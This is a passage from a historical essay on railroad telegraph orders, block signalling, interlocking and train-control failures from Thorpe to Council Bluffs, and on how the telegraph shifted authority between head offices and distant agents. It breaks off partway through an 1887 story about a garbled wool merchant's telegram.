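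Cooper and Robson disagreed about what Cooper had told Robson, according to *Great Railway Disaster*, an English newspaper account reprinted in New Zealand that December. Cooper said he had called out to Robson not to send the message. Robson, who was eighteen, said Cooper had given the instruction and never withdrawn it. Neither disputed that the message lacked Cooper's signature, which the company's rules required. Globe's *The Thorpe Accident*, a reprint from *The Spectator*, adds Robson's admission that he had never before sent one of Cooper's messages unsigned, and that he should have rung for him to sign it.

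Three juries divided the blame differently. *The Thorpe Railway Collision* describes the inquest in the city of Norwich, where the coroner asked the jurors to consider whether Cooper, even if he had cancelled the message, was careless not to do it in writing. They found manslaughter against both men but thought Robson less culpable. A county jury, which considered the deaths outside the city, found manslaughter against Robson and only non-criminal negligence against Cooper. *The Spectator* argued that either both men were at fault or Robson alone was. At the trial in April 1875, the jury acquitted Robson and convicted Cooper, who served eight months in prison.

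No one above the night inspector was criminally charged. The company paid compensation of about £4 million in today's money, then a record. The city jurors asked the company's directors to double the track and to run the trains more punctually, particularly those from London. Tyler recommended stricter discipline and special officers to dispatch trains and alter their passing places.

The official report's appendices also list every cancelled or irregular message about the single line that Norwich had sent since December 1873, according to the Great Eastern Railway Society's *The Official Report into the Fatal Collision near Norwich in 1874* (2014). "Irregular" need not mean unsigned, so the list does not contradict Robson. But the station had nine months of evidence about how its staff handled these messages, and inspectors compiled it only after the collision.

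### Adams and the superintendents

The Great Eastern did not require return messages, and Charles Francis Adams, in *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), blamed the collision on the company's method. Adams, who had served ten years as a railroad commissioner in Massachusetts, held that telegraph collisions almost always came from some defect in how a railroad used the telegraph, such as leaving the work to inexperienced subordinates or not requiring return messages.

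A return message was a sound precaution, but I doubt it would have been enough at Thorpe. Brundall's answer would have gone to Robson, who believed the original message was good and would have confirmed it. The answer would have helped only if Cooper had to see it before he let the express go. Anderson's duplicate order fits the case better. The express driver would have needed his own copy of an order to wait at Norwich for the mail, and either its arrival or its absence might have exposed the misunderstanding on the platform.

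An American accident seven months later had almost the reverse cause. On the night of April 4, 1875, the operator at Tyrone, Iowa, on the Burlington & Missouri, failed to deliver orders to hold an eastbound passenger train until a westbound one arrived. The eastbound train went on toward its usual meeting place at the next station, while the westbound crew, who had received their order, headed for Tyrone. The trains collided on a curve, each going about thirty-five miles an hour. Three trainmen died. No passenger had more than bruises, which Adams attributed to the strength of the cars.

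At Thorpe the clerk sent an order that nobody had signed, and at Tyrone the operator held back a properly issued order. A duplicate order would not have saved the trains at Tyrone, because the wording was not at fault. The Erie's rule that conductors and engineers must answer before any movement could have saved them, if the dispatcher had kept the westbound train waiting until the eastbound crew answered.

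Such accidents gave cautious managers an argument against telegraph orders. Adams reports that the superintendent of a leading Massachusetts railroad told the state's commissioners that relying on the telegraph to control trains was dangerous and had caused many disasters. He expected railroads to abandon the practice soon and return to a timetable and running rules, with no deviations allowed.

The superintendent had a point, because two crews who keep to a sound timetable can't collide head-on. Under telegraph orders, one person miles away can send two obedient crews into each other, and neither crew can discover the error until it sees the other's headlight. Adams conceded that the telegraph had sometimes caused collisions, and that officials at neighboring stations had spent the last minutes before one of them calling for doctors.

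Adams argued that timetables failed in practice because trains ran late. In July 1856, at Camp Hill, near Philadelphia, a Sunday-school excursion was running late on a single track. Its conductor thought he could still reach the next station before a regular train left it. The trains collided, killing sixty-six people, most of them children, and the conductor poisoned himself the next day. Adams thought the conductor was not fully responsible. Under the old system, nobody could tell him where the other train was, so he had guessed. Adams blamed the people who could have given him that information and had not. By 1879, Adams wrote, no board, president or superintendent had any right to run a single-track railroad without using the telegraph systematically, and he wanted the criminal law to punish those who did.

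Adams argued from individual disasters and never compared collision rates on lines with and without telegraph orders, so he could not show how many lives telegraph orders would save. He also cites an accident on the Erie itself, which had a telegraph line and operators. In July 1864 an operator at Lackawaxen told the conductor of a coal train that the track was clear, and the train left on that one man's assurance. It ran into a train carrying some 850 Confederate prisoners under guard, and about sixty of the soldiers aboard died, along with several trainmen.

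### Why the change took so long

In *Iron Horses Versus Lightning Wires*, the historian Benjamin Schwantes argues that American railroad managers resisted using the telegraph to run trains, and continued to do so for decades after the Civil War, even on the Erie and the Pennsylvania. He disputes the usual account in popular histories, that railroads adopted the telegraph within a few years of Minot's ride, and Chandler's remark that "the railroad and the telegraph marched across the continent in unison".

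In the 1840s and 1850s, railroad managers let telegraph companies string wires beside the tracks and occasionally used the telegraph for business messages. Schwantes, in *Disinterest and Distrust*, finds that they considered it expensive and unreliable for running trains. They also had little reason to adopt it quickly, since they considered timetables and fixed intervals between trains safe enough.

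During the Civil War, the disagreement arose inside one organization, the United States Military Railroads. McCallum, its superintendent, wanted to supervise trains and change their movements by telegraph. Schwantes recounts in *At War With Time and Space* that Herman Haupt, a railroad man in the same service, scoffed at this and ran his trains from the field on strict timetables. Haupt's preference was reasonable near a battlefront, where an enemy could cut the wires, because a timetable still works when nobody can send a message. But McCallum's methods won, and Schwantes thinks they became the model for younger managers who learned their trade in the war.

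Schwantes's accounts differ somewhat. In one, the war finally tied the railroads to the telegraph, and in the other, resistance lasted for decades afterward. Both could be true if managers accepted the telegraph for messages and emergencies well before they reorganized daily operations around it. Evidence from the period fits that reading. After a rear-end collision killed twenty-nine people at Revere, Massachusetts, in 1871, investigators found that very few of the state's railroads had any rule about the effect of a telegraph order or what a crew should do on receiving one. When Anderson first recommended the duplicate order in 1883, few railroads used it and many officers had never heard of it. By 1891, about 70,000 miles of American railroad had adopted the Standard Code, a common rulebook that drew heavily on his work.

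Cost explains some of the delay. According to Schwantes, in *Can All Be As Safe By Any Other System*, managers defended American practice after the war as cheaper and more flexible than foreign methods, which would have required more communications equipment and dispatching offices. They also resented the suggestion that anything was wrong. He concludes that they failed to improve safety until the states and the federal government began to regulate them directly. This conclusion may give too little credit to the Standard Code, which the managers wrote themselves, though after years of public complaint and with state commissions already investigating accidents.

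### The 1907 Hours of Service Act

Anderson had advised railroads to limit dispatchers on busy lines to eight hours at a stretch, or six where the work was very heavy, but a company could ignore this advice without anyone outside finding out. An order showed which operator had received it and when. Headquarters checked used orders, if at all, for bad handwriting and broken rules, and those checks would not reveal that the operator had been working since the previous evening.

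In 1907 Congress passed the Hours of Service Act, which limited how many hours dispatchers and telegraph operators could work in any twenty-four-hour period. Schwantes, in *Regulating the Telegraph*, says that companies would in effect have had to double their force of skilled operators to comply, which suggests how long the existing operators had been working. Skilled operators were already scarce, and their union, the Order of Railroad Telegraphers, had been growing stronger and helping to push up their wages.

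The large railroads had been hesitating over whether to replace the telegraph with the telephone. When Congress set out to limit working hours, they responded by moving much of their dispatching to the telephone. This reduced their need for experts, since a person could take an order by telephone without years of practice in Morse code. Managers later praised the telephone, and some argued that it was ideally suited to running a railroad, unlike the telegraph.

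## Signals that prevent an unsafe move, 1856–1942

The telephone made orders easier to send, but a dispatcher could still direct two trains onto the same stretch of track, and repeating orders back still caught only some errors. Block working and interlocking, which English railways developed in the mid-nineteenth century, used locks and electric circuits to stop a signalman from making certain dangerous moves, even if he intended to make them or had misunderstood the situation.

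### One train to a section

Before the block system, railroads kept trains on the same track apart by time. According to Adams, a station master on one of the main lines in Massachusetts held up his fingers to each passing engineer, one for every minute since the last train had gone by. The engineer learned when that train had left the station, but not whether it had since stopped around a curve.

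The block system kept trains apart by distance. A railroad divided its line into sections, or blocks, with a signalman at the start of each. He kept his signal at danger until the signalman at the far end reported that the last train had left the block. In stricter versions, the equipment enforced this rule. The American signal engineer Rudd describes one such version in *Fifty Years of Signalling in the United States*. On the New York Central, where he helped install it from 1892, a signalman could not clear his signal until the next man along the line pressed a plunger that unlocked it.

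English companies adopted the block system for capacity as well as safety. Their traffic had outgrown the older methods, and Adams claimed that they safely moved fourteen trains where one Massachusetts superintendent moved one.

### Thirteen safe combinations out of sixty-four

At a junction, the signalman had to set the switches and then the matching signals. If he set a switch for the branch but cleared the signal for the main line, the engineer would take the curve at full speed. English companies first put the switch and signal levers together in one cabin, which made such mistakes rarer. By about 1856 they had a workable form of interlocking. When the signalman moved a lever, bars beneath the levers slid and locked the ones that conflicted with it.

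The early locks wore down quickly, and worn locks created a new danger by leaving switches not quite closed. Engineers later moved the locking to the spring catch on each lever's handle. When the signalman grasped a handle, he locked every conflicting lever before he moved his own.

Adams took his example from an English textbook by Barry. A double-track branch joins a double-track main line, and the signalman has two switch levers and four signal levers. Each lever has two positions, so the signals can stand in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways and the switches in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, which makes 64 combinations. Only 13 are safe. One can reconstruct that number for a layout in which trains leaving for the branch must cross the track of trains arriving on the main line:

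| Switch for departing trains | Switch for arriving trains | Signals that may show clear | Safe combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | Main line | Either matching signal, both or neither | 4 |
| Main line | Branch | Either matching signal, both or neither | 4 |
| Branch | Branch | Either matching signal, both or neither | 4 |
| Branch | Main line | None, because the two routes cross | 1 |

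At Cannon Street station in London, two men in a gallery above the tracks worked nearly seventy levers. Seventy levers with two positions each have 2⁷⁰ combinations, or about 1.2 × 10²¹, and each lever fewer halves the total. Barry's estimate of millions was far too low. The interlocking allowed 808 combinations. A trained signalman would never have tried most of the others, so the ratio doesn't measure the danger. But the station handled 652 trains a day in 1870, and Captain Tyler, who later led the Thorpe inquiry, thought that without interlocking the men could not have worked for an hour without an accident.

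The signalman still chose which train went first, but the engineer who designed the locking had decided in advance which moves were possible. If the designer or installer made a mistake, somebody had to find it by testing. At Yonkers in the 1890s, Rudd's crew found during tests that a foreman had set all the cranks the wrong way round.

Interlocking also left gaps. Tyler pointed out that a signalman could clear his signal, let a train approach, set the signal back to stop and then move the switch while the train was passing over it. One man did this in 1870, and engineers afterwards added a device to prevent it.

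Written clearance cards left another gap, which was harder to close. On the New York Central, if a signal would not clear, the signalman could check the track and give the crew a card allowing them to pass it. At Crawbuckie Switches, an inexperienced man pulled the wrong lever and opened a switch into a siding. The locks then correctly kept the main-line signal at danger. He apparently took this for a fault and issued a card, and the train ran through the siding and off its far end into a marsh.

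### When the signal itself breaks

Adams thought it essential to any block system that the signal rest at danger in case of accident, derangement or doubt. Rudd describes two inventions by William Robinson, the second of which met this rule. In 1870, at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, Robinson had a train's wheels complete an electric circuit between the rails, and the current set the signal to stop. If a wire broke, the signal stayed clear even with a train on the track. In 1872 he reversed the principle, so that current through the rails held the signal at clear until a train's wheels diverted it. A broken wire, like a train, now sent the signal to stop.

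This protects against a loss of current but not against a part that sticks. Rudd once found a signal showing clear although a switch beyond it was open. A large spider had been crushed in the mechanism, and its remains had glued the signal in place.

A signal that goes to danger whenever it breaks also stops many trains unnecessarily. When Rudd took charge of signals on a division of the New York, New Haven and Hartford in 1894, each one failed five or six times a year, often because damp had kept it from clearing after a storm. His superintendent accused him of inefficiency, saying there had been no failures before he came. Rudd replied that the superintendent had heard only of the failures engineers chose to report, and that most engineers ignored the signals. Rudd set the signals to stop, and the two men hid in the bushes beside the line. The Boston express and a local train both ran past,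 whistling the prescribed acknowledgment without slowing down.

The superintendent wanted to suspend the crews, but Rudd talked him out of it because punishing them would have shown that management had either been inattentive or known all along. Instead, the superintendent warned the engineers that discipline would begin on a set date. Rudd had already told his own maintenance men that he would not punish them for a failure, but would dismiss anyone who concealed one. When he left six years later, the rate was 0.3 failures per signal per year. He had also rebuilt the batteries and circuits, so honest reporting was only part of the reason for that rate.

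### Whether safety devices make men careless

Managers who opposed the new devices argued that men would come to rely on them and stop looking out for themselves. McCallum had worried about brakes for the same reason. British managers even left engine drivers exposed to wind and rain because they thought a comfortable driver would fall asleep. The Midland Railway formally protested in June 1866 when the government required interlocking on new lines, and declined responsibility for the results.

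Tyler answered the argument in his reports for 1872 and 1873. He accepted that men sometimes trusted equipment too much, but said experience showed the risk was much greater without it. Where equipment was missing, station masters, signalmen and drivers got into difficulties every day and had to get out of them as best they could. The more often they took risks to get the work done, "the less they think of it", and the harder it became to make them obey rules whose purpose they didn't see. Proper equipment made safe habits and stricter discipline possible.

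Both kinds of carelessness are plausible, so settling the dispute requires knowing which caused more accidents. According to *Railway Accidents Resolution* in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, inspectors attributed 60 accidents in 1870 to the lack of interlocking, 43 to the lack of the block system and 10 to weak brakes. The inspectors wanted companies to buy these devices, and their list doesn't show how many accidents overconfidence caused where companies already had them.

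Adams compared American and British crossings. Where two American railroads crossed on the level, the usual precaution was a rule that every train must stop first. Trains collided at such crossings 104 times from 1873 to 1878. Britain, which protected its crossings by interlocking, had nine such accidents from 1870 to 1878. Adams did not allow for the number of crossings in each country, but the gap is large enough to support Tyler's view.

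Tyler's opinion did not bind the companies, though. According to Hansard, a speaker in the House of Lords explained in 1877 that no Act of Parliament gave the Board of Trade executive authority over railways. The Board could insist on interlocking before a new line opened, but on older lines it had to persuade the companies.

### The operator or the circuit

British officials held that automatic devices should serve as "additions to, and not as substitutions for" machinery operated by competent signalmen. The signalman was to observe, judge and act, and the machine was to stop him if he made a mistake.

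Adams expected Americans to choose differently, because the English block system needed many skilled operators and labor in the United States was scarce. He predicted that American railroads would use electric circuits in place of operators wherever possible, which would also remove the risks of "human forgetfulness, drowsiness and weakness of nerves". In the Hall system, which several New England lines were already using, passing wheels worked the signals. A signal could also go to danger automatically when anyone opened a switch. A station agent could still stop trains within half a mile or more in an emergency.

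The Old Colony Railroad had installed Hall signals on part of its line near Boston but, to save money, had left them out where it expected little danger, including at the Foundry switch near Wollaston. On the evening of October 8, 1878, a short-handed freight crew opened the track there to collect some empty cars. They believed that a late excursion train had already reached Boston, but it was still approaching, with two locomotives and twenty-one cars. Against the rules, the crew put out no signals to protect themselves.

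The freight engineer got his train out of the way in time. The switches, if left alone, would then have guided the excursion train into the siding, where it could have stopped. But the freight conductor ran to the lever to set the route back to the main track, and the locomotive struck the switch when he had moved it only halfway. Nineteen people died and more than fifty were seriously injured.

Adams blamed the missing connection. If the company had wired the switch to the signals, opening it would have signaled that the track was blocked. He estimated that avoiding this small expense cost the company more than $300,000. Adams was campaigning for automatic signals, but his reasoning holds, because a wired switch would not have depended on the crew's memory. The accident also fits Tyler's view, since the crew were reckless at a switch that had no safeguard. But it can't show whether crews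 behaved better at the protected switches, where the same lapse would probably have delayed a train and left nothing for a commissioner to investigate.

### Discipline as a signalman saw it

Thirty years later, Fagan (1908), who had spent twenty-seven years as a telegraph operator and towerman, described how crews responded to signals in *Confessions of a Railroad Signalman*. The book begins with an accident near his tower in 1892. On a foggy night, a freight train running at nearly full speed passed a caution signal and hit a passenger train standing at the next signal. The signals and the rules were in order, but crews all along the line had long ignored caution signals in clear weather. Fagan estimated that not one engineer in fifty slowed for them.

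He saw the same habit elsewhere. After a serious wreck, his railroad ordered that anyone who set a signal to stop must then wait before moving a switch, in case a train had already passed the signal. In one month he saw men break this rule eighteen times on a single division. When a conductor signed a train order for his absent engineer, Fagan made him fetch the engineer from half a mile away. The conductor protested that no operator had ever objected before, and Fagan soon found proof that this was true.

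Fagan thought it remarkable that he could see from his tower how a rule worked in practice, while managers seldom tried to. He put most of the blame on the men, and believed that the interests of employees and their unions had come to outweigh the public's. Rudd's afternoon in the bushes suggests that managers deserve more of the blame than Fagan gave them. An engineer who slowed for a caution signal lost time and usually found the track clear. If he didn't slow, he heard nothing from his superiors.

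Fagan also reports figures from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator. Over one period, lines where telegraph operators worked the block signals had thirteen collisions, all of which the Commission attributed to operators. Lines with automatic signals had seven, which it attributed to engineers. The Commission reasoned that an operator's presence had kept engineers alert. Without the number of trains on each kind of line, the totals can't show which was safer, but they suggest that automatic signals removed the operator's mistakes and left the engineer's, with nobody beside the track to notice them.

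Signals that kept trains apart could not prevent most railroad deaths. *Death Rode the Rails* (Aldrich, 2010) puts the American toll for 1907 at nearly twelve thousand passengers, workers and others, from all causes. *The redoubtable Captain Tyler*, from the Friends of the National Railway Museum, reports that in Britain in 1873, 160 passengers died in the accidents that inspectors investigated, while 1,212 railway workers, trespassers and others were killed.

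### Abermule, January 26, 1921

The Cambrian Railways in Wales used electric instruments meant to make head-on collisions nearly impossible on its single-track line. Each section had an instrument at either end, holding metal tablets with the section's name in raised letters. No train could enter the section unless its driver had one of these tablets. A man could take one out only if the man at the other end released it. Neither instrument would then release another until somebody had put the first one back, so two trains could not hold tablets for the same section at once.

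The section west of Abermule had worked this way since 1890, and the Ministry of Transport report (1921) says that experts had considered the risk of an accident "so remote as to be negligible". On January 26, 1921, a slow train and an express collided head-on a mile from the station. Seventeen people died and 36 were injured.

The two trains should have passed each other at Abermule:

1. At 11:52 the signalman, Jones, accepted the slow train from the east. He then left the office for his signal box.
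2. At 11:56 the next station to the west, Newtown, offered the express. Rogers, a porter aged 17, released a tablet for it, told nobody, and went to set the switches at the far end of the station. The express left at 11:59, and the bell announcing it rang in an empty room.
3. At about 12:02 the slow train came in. Thompson, a clerk aged 15, took the tablet from its engine and handed it to the relief stationmaster, Lewis, who had been out in the yard looking for a wagon. Thompson said he had asked Lewis to change it. Lewis understood that Thompson had already changed it and that the train was to go on.
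4. Lewis gave the same tablet back to the slow train's fireman without reading it. The fireman and driver did not read it either. Jones had cleared the signals, and the train left for Newtown with a tablet for the section it had just come through.

The instruments had worked correctly. They had issued one tablet for the section to Newtown, and the express was carrying it. Its driver and fireman had both read the tablet, as the rules required. But no mechanism connected the tablets to the signals, so the slow train could get a clear signal without the right tablet.

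There were other signs of the mistake. A dial in the office showed that somebody had withdrawn a tablet for the express, but nobody looked at it. Rogers found that he couldn't move his switches, then saw Lewis waving the slow train away. He concluded that someone must have changed the meeting place, because otherwise the stationmaster would not be letting the train go.

Neither Rogers nor Thompson had authority to use the instruments, though they had done so for some time with the knowledge of the stationmaster, his relief and the signalman. Their handwriting in the train book showed that they had used them. The chief traffic inspector, who often passed through the station and was on the slow train that day, said he would have noticed such a practice. Another inspector had seen the porter work the instruments about twice while the stationmaster watched, and had assumed the porter was being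 trained.

The Ministry's inspector blamed Lewis, Jones and the slow train's crew, and, to a lesser extent, the two boys. He held the regular stationmaster, who was on leave, mainly responsible for the slack practice, and faulted the traffic inspectors for missing it. He recommended linking the tablets to the starting signals at stations like Abermule, which would have kept the slow train's signal at danger.

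This accident supports the managers' argument more strongly than Wollaston does. Everyone treated a tablet in its holder as proof that somebody had checked, and the official view that the danger was negligible can't have encouraged checking. But the tablet machine's overall record supports Tyler. Hansard (1921) records the Minister of Transport telling the Commons that the Cambrian had had only one other single-line accident since it introduced electric tablets.

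### Council Bluffs, October 23, 1942

American regulators turned to machinery that could stop a train when its engineer ignored a signal. In June 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train control, and *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* reports that it added 45 more in January 1924. The companies complied very reluctantly, according to *The Great Western Railway Automatic Train Control*. An analysis in the trade journal Railway Signaling (1924) argued that the devices would prevent far fewer collisions than the Commission's examples suggested.

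The Chicago & North Western had such a system on its double track in western Iowa. Each engine carried an indicator in the cab, and the only signals beside the line were at interlockings. The indicator changed from green to red over yellow when the train came within about two and a half miles of one ahead. A warning sounded, and the brakes came on automatically unless the engineer acknowledged the warning and slowed to 23 miles an hour.

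On the morning of October 23, 1942, a freight train was moving toward Council Bluffs at 15 to 18 miles an hour. The dispatcher had told its crew that an express-mail train behind them was about an hour late. The rules required the crew to get out of its way, obtain a written order, or have the flagman protect the rear of their train with flags or flares. Crews commonly did none of these things when they knew an express was late. The flagman stayed in the caboose and later said he had relied on the train control to slow the express.

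The express approached at about 70 miles an hour with a green light in the cab. Its engineer was watching the track, saw the caboose about 1,200 feet ahead and braked, but still hit it at about 60. The collision injured eleven people. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Investigation No. 2659* (1943) found that the collision happened because the train control had failed and the railroad had neither enforced nor obeyed its rules.

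Investigators never reproduced the failure, and the equipment beside the track worked in every test. But they found that the locomotive's front wheels had become magnetized enough to create stray voltages in the receiving coils, and that its signal equipment could show green with less current than it should have needed. A stray current might therefore have imitated the signal for a clear track. Robinson's principle of 1872 did not protect against this, because it set the signal to danger only when current was missing.

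The flagman did what managers in the 1870s had predicted, and later researchers would call it automation bias. But his shortcut was also common among crews, and Fagan had watched similar ones in yards without any train control. Rear-end collisions had happened before such systems existed, as at Revere in 1871, so one collision can't show that the equipment made flagmen worse. In this case, the crew could not know that the protection they relied on had failed, because the failure was on the other train. The express engineer could not tell either, since a green light looked the same whether the track was clear or the equipment was faulty.

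The Commission recommended that the railroad enforce its rules and install trackside signals in addition to its cab signals. A fault on the locomotive would not have affected the trackside signals, and the engineer would have seen one showing stop while his cab signal still showed green.

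## Head offices and distant agents joined by telegraph, 1850s–1914

A dispatcher could run trains from an office because nearly everything he needed to know fitted into a telegram: which train, which station, what time. Governments and companies also used the telegraph to direct generals, ambassadors, salesmen and tax collectors, whose circumstances were harder to describe in a few words. Many of these agents complained that the telegraph moved their decisions to the capital. Some were right, but the best measurements, from the American civil service, suggest the opposite.

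### The Crimean cable, 1855

Early in the Crimean War, British army dispatches took sixty hours to travel 300 miles across the Black Sea to Varna and then overland to Bucharest, where they could be telegraphed to London. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Bodies on the wire*, a temporary undersea cable from Balaklava to Varna had cut the total time to five hours by April 1855. Hansard records the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, telling the Commons on April 26 that the line was open but had so far carried no other news.

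General Simpson, who succeeded Lord Raglan as British commander, reportedly complained that "the confounded telegraph has ruined everything". The blog Slightly Intrepid (2013) attributes the remark to the writer Tom Standage, who says that trivial inquiries from London had exasperated Simpson. Inquiries are not orders, but answering them leaves a general less time to command, and he knows that somebody at home is forming an opinion.

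A. W. Kinglake, who wrote an eight-volume history of the war, called the telegraph "that new and dangerous magic". He thought the British government had not abused it, but that the French had it worse because the emperor, Napoleon III, could telegraph their commander, Canrobert. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* reports that a later French commander, Pélissier, also had to listen to the emperor's advice.

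Britain and France could both telegraph their generals, so the cable alone can't explain why the French government interfered more than the British. Napoleon III thought himself a strategist and could use the cable as he liked. The evidence comes mostly from generals and their sympathizers, who had reason to blame their governments when things went badly, and no one knows how the campaign would have gone without the advice.

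The cable brought a general's account to Paris or London sooner, but he still chose what to put in it, and no one there could see the ground. Ministers gained one independent check, because newspapers sent short dispatches over the same line. A field telegraph of 24 miles also connected Raglan's headquarters with eight stations, so he could reach his subordinates more easily at the same time as his superiors were reaching him.

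Colonial governors kept their freedom to act until the telegraph reached them. When Indian soldiers revolted in May 1857, the telegraph did not yet run all the way to London, so the news arrived by a roundabout route. The governor-general in Calcutta had to decide how to respond before his superiors knew of the revolt, and they could judge his decisions only afterwards. A governor with a cable could ask for troops immediately, but his superiors could also send him unwelcome orders within a day.

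### Ambassadors "at the end of the wire"

Spokojny (2023), reviewing a book on ambassadors, reports that Palmerston exclaimed "By God, this is the end of diplomacy!" when he received his first diplomatic telegram in the 1860s. The story may be embellished, since Palmerston was already answering questions about telegrams from the Crimea in 1855. Spokojny adds that the prediction never entirely came true.

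Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Vienna, deplored the "telegraphic demoralisation" of diplomats who had once had to act for themselves and were now content to wait for instructions. The diplomats he described had given up their own judgment as much as they had lost it. If an ambassador stops forming his own view because London will send one, London loses the person best placed to point out its mistakes.

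The historian David Paull Nickles tested such complaints in his book *Under the Wire*. According to Publishers Weekly, he began with the War of 1812, a crisis from before the telegraph, and concluded that telegraphy did not always deprive diplomats of autonomy. The earlier crisis is a useful comparison because slow mail did not make an envoy free. He carried written instructions, and his government could recall him for ignoring them. Older diplomats who complained of lost independence may have remembered more of it than diplomats had ever really had. Nickles nevertheless thinks the telegraph helped to centralize foreign ministries.

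He also argues that faster exchanges invited more emotional decisions and gave an angry public more influence. In the *Trent* affair, one of his cases, an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* in November 1861 and took off two Confederate envoys. No working cable yet crossed the Atlantic, so each message took well over a week by ship, and both governments had time to back away from war. One critic quoted in TheArticle said the telegraph tempted officials to give off-hand answers to questions that deserved more thought. It let foreign ministers intervene in a dispute on the day it began, when they often knew the least about it.

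### Salesmen, meatpackers and markets

Businesses used the telegraph to deal with strangers as well as with their own agents. In *The Telegraph's Effect on Nineteenth Century Markets and Firms*, Yates (1986) asked when the telegraph led companies to rely on markets and when it led them to do more of the work themselves.

Suppose a manufacturer in Chicago can sell in New York through an independent merchant or its own sales office. The merchant is usually cheaper, because he spreads his costs over many clients, and the manufacturer can easily replace him. But finding, comparing and bargaining with merchants takes many messages. The telegraph lowered the cost of doing this, which favored the merchant. It also joined local markets into national ones, which favored the sales office because the manufacturer had far more merchants to compare.

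In Yates's view, the outcome depended largely on the goods. Wheat sold easily by telegram once the exchanges had agreed on standard grades, since a buyer could order a grade without seeing the grain. A steam boiler needed long explanation and later repair, so its maker trained its own salesmen. Meat was simple to grade but spoiled, so Swift and Armour, the Chicago meatpackers, took over their own distribution and used the telegraph to coordinate shipments from midwestern slaughterhouses to the East. Each spent around $200,000 a year on the telegraph. At fifty cents for ten words, the usual rate between Chicago and New York by then, that would buy more than a thousand ten-word messages a day.

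The packers' head offices gained control of decisions that independent wholesalers would otherwise have made, such as which city should get the next carload. Yates did not measure whether the head offices also took decisions away from their own branch managers. Unlike an independent wholesaler, a Swift branch manager had a boss, but his job had not existed before.

Field (1992), in *The Magnetic Telegraph, Price and Quantity Data, and the New Management*, was unsure how much the rapid transmission of prices had contributed to growth, but more certain that companies had saved capital by using the telegraph to control the movement and storage of goods. Field (1998), in *The Telegraphic Transmission of Financial Asset Prices and Orders to Trade*, added that faster trading in securities had probably brought society a much smaller return. Head offices could manage shipments and warehouse stocks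 well from a distance because clerks could record where goods were and how much was stored, then report this by telegram. The Erie's dispatchers could manage trains for much the same reason.

Companies also wrote their telegrams in code, to save words and keep their business private. In the 1880s a private code halved Du Pont's telegraph costs compared with a general commercial code. Operators could no longer tell when a coded message had been garbled.

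### Washington and its field offices, 1817–1905

In the early nineteenth century, the federal government could barely supervise its employees outside the capital. Land Office inspectors typically visited each local office once a year. The collector of customs in New York from 1829 to 1838 is thought to have taken more than $1 million through embezzlement and bribes. In 1837 a senior Treasury official wrote that the only reliable safeguard against fraud lay in "the heart and conscience" of the person handling the money. Departments therefore appointed people vouched for by someone they trusted, and new administrations replaced them with their own friends.

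Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, studied what happened as Washington became easier to reach. They digitized 15,801 pages of the *Official Register*, a list of federal employees that the government published every two years, for 1817 to 1905. From these pages they collected the job, workplace, pay and birthplace of 304,441 people, leaving out the Post Office, the largest department. They then calculated the fastest travel time between Washington and every county in each decade, by any combination of stagecoach, boat and train.

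A simple comparison would mislead, because a railroad also made a county richer, and a richer county had more for the government to tax. Mastrorocco and Teso dealt with this in three ways:

1. They controlled for the track inside each county, so that their estimates depend on railroads built elsewhere that happened to shorten the trip to Washington.
2. They controlled for how easily the county could trade with all other counties.
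3. They checked whether travel times to eight other cities, including New York and Chicago, had the same effect. Travel times to those cities did not predict whether a county had a federal presence.

One example is a pair of Ohio counties, Medina and Adams. Neither gained any railroad track between 1840 and 1860, and railroads elsewhere improved their access to trade by about the same amount. But in the 1840s the trip to Washington became 20 percent shorter from Medina and only 4 percent shorter from Adams. In the 1850s it shortened more from Adams. The method compares many such differences.

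The table gives the main estimates for a one-standard-deviation fall in travel time, which cuts the trip by somewhat more than half.

| Outcome in a county | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Chance of having any federal employee | 10 points higher, about a third above the average |
| Chance of having a federal manager, for the same number of employees | About 12 points higher, on an average of 32 percent |
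| Share of managers and clerks leaving within two years | 10 points lower |
| Share of employees born in the South, after the Civil War | 14 points higher, on an average of 26 percent |
| Number of manual and other non-clerical workers | No significant change |

Better-connected places thus received more managers. They also had fewer employees who shared a surname with someone in the same office, a rough sign of family hiring. The result for Southerners suggests that Washington would employ people it distrusted if it could monitor them. Before the war, shorter trips had no such effect. Federal presence grew mainly in the tax bureaus, where a dishonest officer could do the most damage by undervaluing goods.

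Shorter trips would also have helped Washington advise local officials on difficult cases, and Mastrorocco and Teso accept that this may explain some of the growth. But they argue that if advice were the whole explanation, Washington would have kept more of the hard decisions and appointed fewer local managers.

The *Register* lists job titles, which are an imperfect measure of authority. The head of a local land office counts as a manager even if he referred every doubtful claim to Washington. The study also has no count of inspections, so its evidence for closer monitoring is shorter journeys. Travel time was also associated, though much less strongly, with the number of clerks a decade earlier, so some of these offices may have been growing already.

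The published estimates use only railroad data. An earlier version of the research also used the spread of telegraph offices up to 1852, and Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* (2024) reports that the results were similar. This was true for authority and turnover. Each additional place with a telegraph office was associated with a 2.7-percentage-point rise in a county's chance of having a federal manager and a 4.6-point fall in the share of employees leaving. However, telegraph offices did not make a county more likely to have any federal employees. The telegraph figures are weaker evidence than the railroad ones because telegraph companies went first to busy towns and the comparison did not adjust for access to trade.

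The generals' complaints and the federal figures are compatible. Britain would have had a commander in the Crimea even without a cable, so ministers could use the cable only to inform themselves, help him or interfere. In a remote American county, the alternative to a supervised manager was often an official appointed through personal connections, or no office at all. Washington could give a distant official more authority because it could find out sooner how he used it. McCallum had given his division superintendents authority on the same terms.

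### One dot in a wool merchant's telegram, 1887

Distant agents could obey an order promptly and still do the wrong thing if the message changed on the way. Railroad crews had to repeat an order back before they moved. Commercial telegraph companies charged an extra half of a message's price to repeat it, and they decided who paid for mistakes by whether the sender had bought the repetition.

In June 1887 Frank Primrose, a Philadelphia wool dealer, sent his agent William Toland to Kansas and Colorado to buy 50,000 pounds of wool and then wait for orders. Toland did so. On June 16 Primrose wired him a message in a private code that included the words "bay all kinds quo", which meant "I have bought all kinds, five hundred thousand pounds". Toland received "buy all kinds quo" and bought about 300,000 pounds. Primrose lost more than $20,000 settling with the sellers.

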